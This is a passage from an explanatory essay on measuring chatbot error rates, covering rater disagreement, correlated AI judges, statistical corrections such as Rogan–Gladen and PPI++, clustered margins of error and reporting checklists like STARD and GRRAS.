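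Training and adjudication therefore suit errors that someone can check against a source, such as an altered quotation, an invented statute or the wrong position for a catheter tip. Reporting the distribution of ratings suits judgements of severity, tone and completeness, including whether a patient with asthma can safely wait for a same-day appointment. One answer may need both. Whether a chatbot overlooked a blood result is a question of fact, but doctors may legitimately differ on how urgent the result made the case. Discussing the urgency is still useful because it can expose a forgotten guideline, but the raters shouldn't have to agree on a label.

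### AI judges and the labels behind them

AI models can judge thousands of answers cheaply, but adding more models is a poor substitute for adding independent raters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven companies judged how the two statements in each of 1,000 pairs were related, and each pair had 100 human labels. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the judges provide about as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6.

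All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if the judges were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The Dawid–Skene model and other weighting schemes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges. Kohli counts a judge as wrong if it disagrees with the human majority, and deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. Some of the shared errors may therefore be defensible minority readings.

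A different approach is to have people label a small sample and use it to correct a single AI judge's results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the sample to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then apply the Rogan–Gladen formula. They tested this on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two AI responses. The correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models, but the uncertainty ranges were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

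The researchers also asked when this method beats using the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena. Their formula implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must be right about 85% of the time to help at all, even if half the answers are faulty. If only 5% are faulty, the judge must be right about 96% of the time, so with this method AI judges are least likely to help on the systems that err least.

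PPI++, a version of a method called prediction-powered inference, uses the human labels differently. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) writes it as

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (AI rate overall − AI rate in the sample)

Suppose people find errors in 6% of a labelled sample, while an AI judge flags 16% of the sample and 14% of all answers. The sample seems to contain slightly more errors than the rest, so the method lowers the estimate from 6% to 4% with λ = 1, or to 5% with λ = 0.5. The method sets λ to reduce the variance, so it can give a weak judge little weight.

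PPI++ needs a labelled sample that represents the answers being tested. Lee and colleagues show that the basic version, with λ = 1, becomes biased if errors are more or less common in the sample than in those answers, while Rogan–Gladen does not. But Rogan–Gladen needs the judge to be equally accurate on the sample and on the answers being tested, which may not hold if a developer reuses last year's sample for a new model. The judge's sensitivity and its flags also need to use the same unit of analysis. *Catching One in Five* treats its correction as a rough illustration because its sensitivity was for types of defect, while its flags were for single turns of a conversation.

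A corrected rate can be accurate even if many individual labels are wrong. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 mistakes in one direction and 16 in the other, which left the rate off by only four points. Such a judge can help estimate a rate but is much less useful for deciding which answers to withdraw.

All these methods depend on the standard used to produce the human labels. Lee and colleagues assume that people do not disagree, or that an agreed procedure has settled their disagreements. If the tenants' charity calibrated an AI judge on its lawyers' labels, the correction would target 30% under an "any rater" rule and 6% under an "all raters" rule. More AI judgements could narrow the margin of error around either figure, but would not make it a better choice. Showing the AI's verdicts to the human labellers, as the recommender study did, also shifts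 their labels towards the verdicts those labels are meant to test.

### Margins of error for repeated questions and few raters

The usual margin of error is calculated as if every judgement were independent. If questions come in groups of m similar ones, and answers within each group have a correlation of ρ, N answers provide about as much information as N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Kohli used the same formula for judges.

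ChatGPT Health answered each of four emergency cases 16 times, and most of its failures were in the two asthma cases. That pattern implies a correlation of about 0.6 between answers to the same case. The 64 answers therefore provide about as much information as six independent ones, and the margin of error around the 51.6% failure rate grows from ±12 percentage points to nearly ±40. With only four cases, even this wider margin is a rough approximation.

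Researchers can avoid the formula by using a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI classifier to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. The 65,704 pairs came from only 82 papers, so the researchers drew 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, and kept all the pairs from each. They also redrew the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, which came from 70 and 94 human-labelled pairs, and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction. They repeated this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the margin of error.

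Judgments are also grouped by rater. Suppose the charity's lawyers flagged 25, 16 and 10 of the same 100 answers. The average is 17%, and the usual margin for 100 answers is about seven points either side. But as an estimate of what housing lawyers in general would flag, the average rests on a sample of three lawyers, and the margin is about 19 points. The charity would need more lawyers to narrow it much, since adding answers would have little effect. A study with many questions and many raters should resample both.

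### What to publish

Medical researchers already have checklists that cover much of this, and evaluators of chatbots could borrow from them. STARD 2015 lists 30 items for studies of diagnostic accuracy, and *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for AI. The 2011 Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) have 15 items on raters, according to *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies*.

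A report should give the error rate at every severity threshold it recorded and explain why it uses one as the main threshold. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* notes that STARD requires a definition of the cut-offs. A dental guideline, *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, also asks whether researchers chose the cut-offs before or after collecting the data. It warns that picking the cut-off that maximises a test's performance can exaggerate its accuracy. An AI developer could make a product look more accurate in the same way by deciding after collecting the data that minor errors don't count.

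Researchers should report the rate under each aggregation rule next to the headline figure, which for the charity means 30%, 15% and 6%. Better still, they can follow Plank's advice and release each rater's labels, at least for part of the data, so that readers can apply their own rule.

Under the GRRAS checklist, studies should report the number of raters, whether they worked independently, and their agreement with its statistical uncertainty. *Handheld Dynamometer for Hamstring Strength Test Using Two Different Hand Placements/Methods* includes the full checklist. An overall kappa could satisfy the agreement item, but agreement on the flagged category is more informative when errors are rare.

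Where people do the same work as the AI, the report should also give their error rate on the same cases, as judged by the same raters. The raters should not know who produced each output. The STARD reporting guideline likewise covers whether the people reading a test were masked.

Finally, to check a correction or make their own, readers need a table of the counts behind a rater's sensitivity and specificity, like the one for the 1,000 chatbot answers. STARD also includes this table in its recommendations, but researchers often leave it out. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 diagnostic accuracy studies in *European Radiology*, and fewer than a fifth included it.
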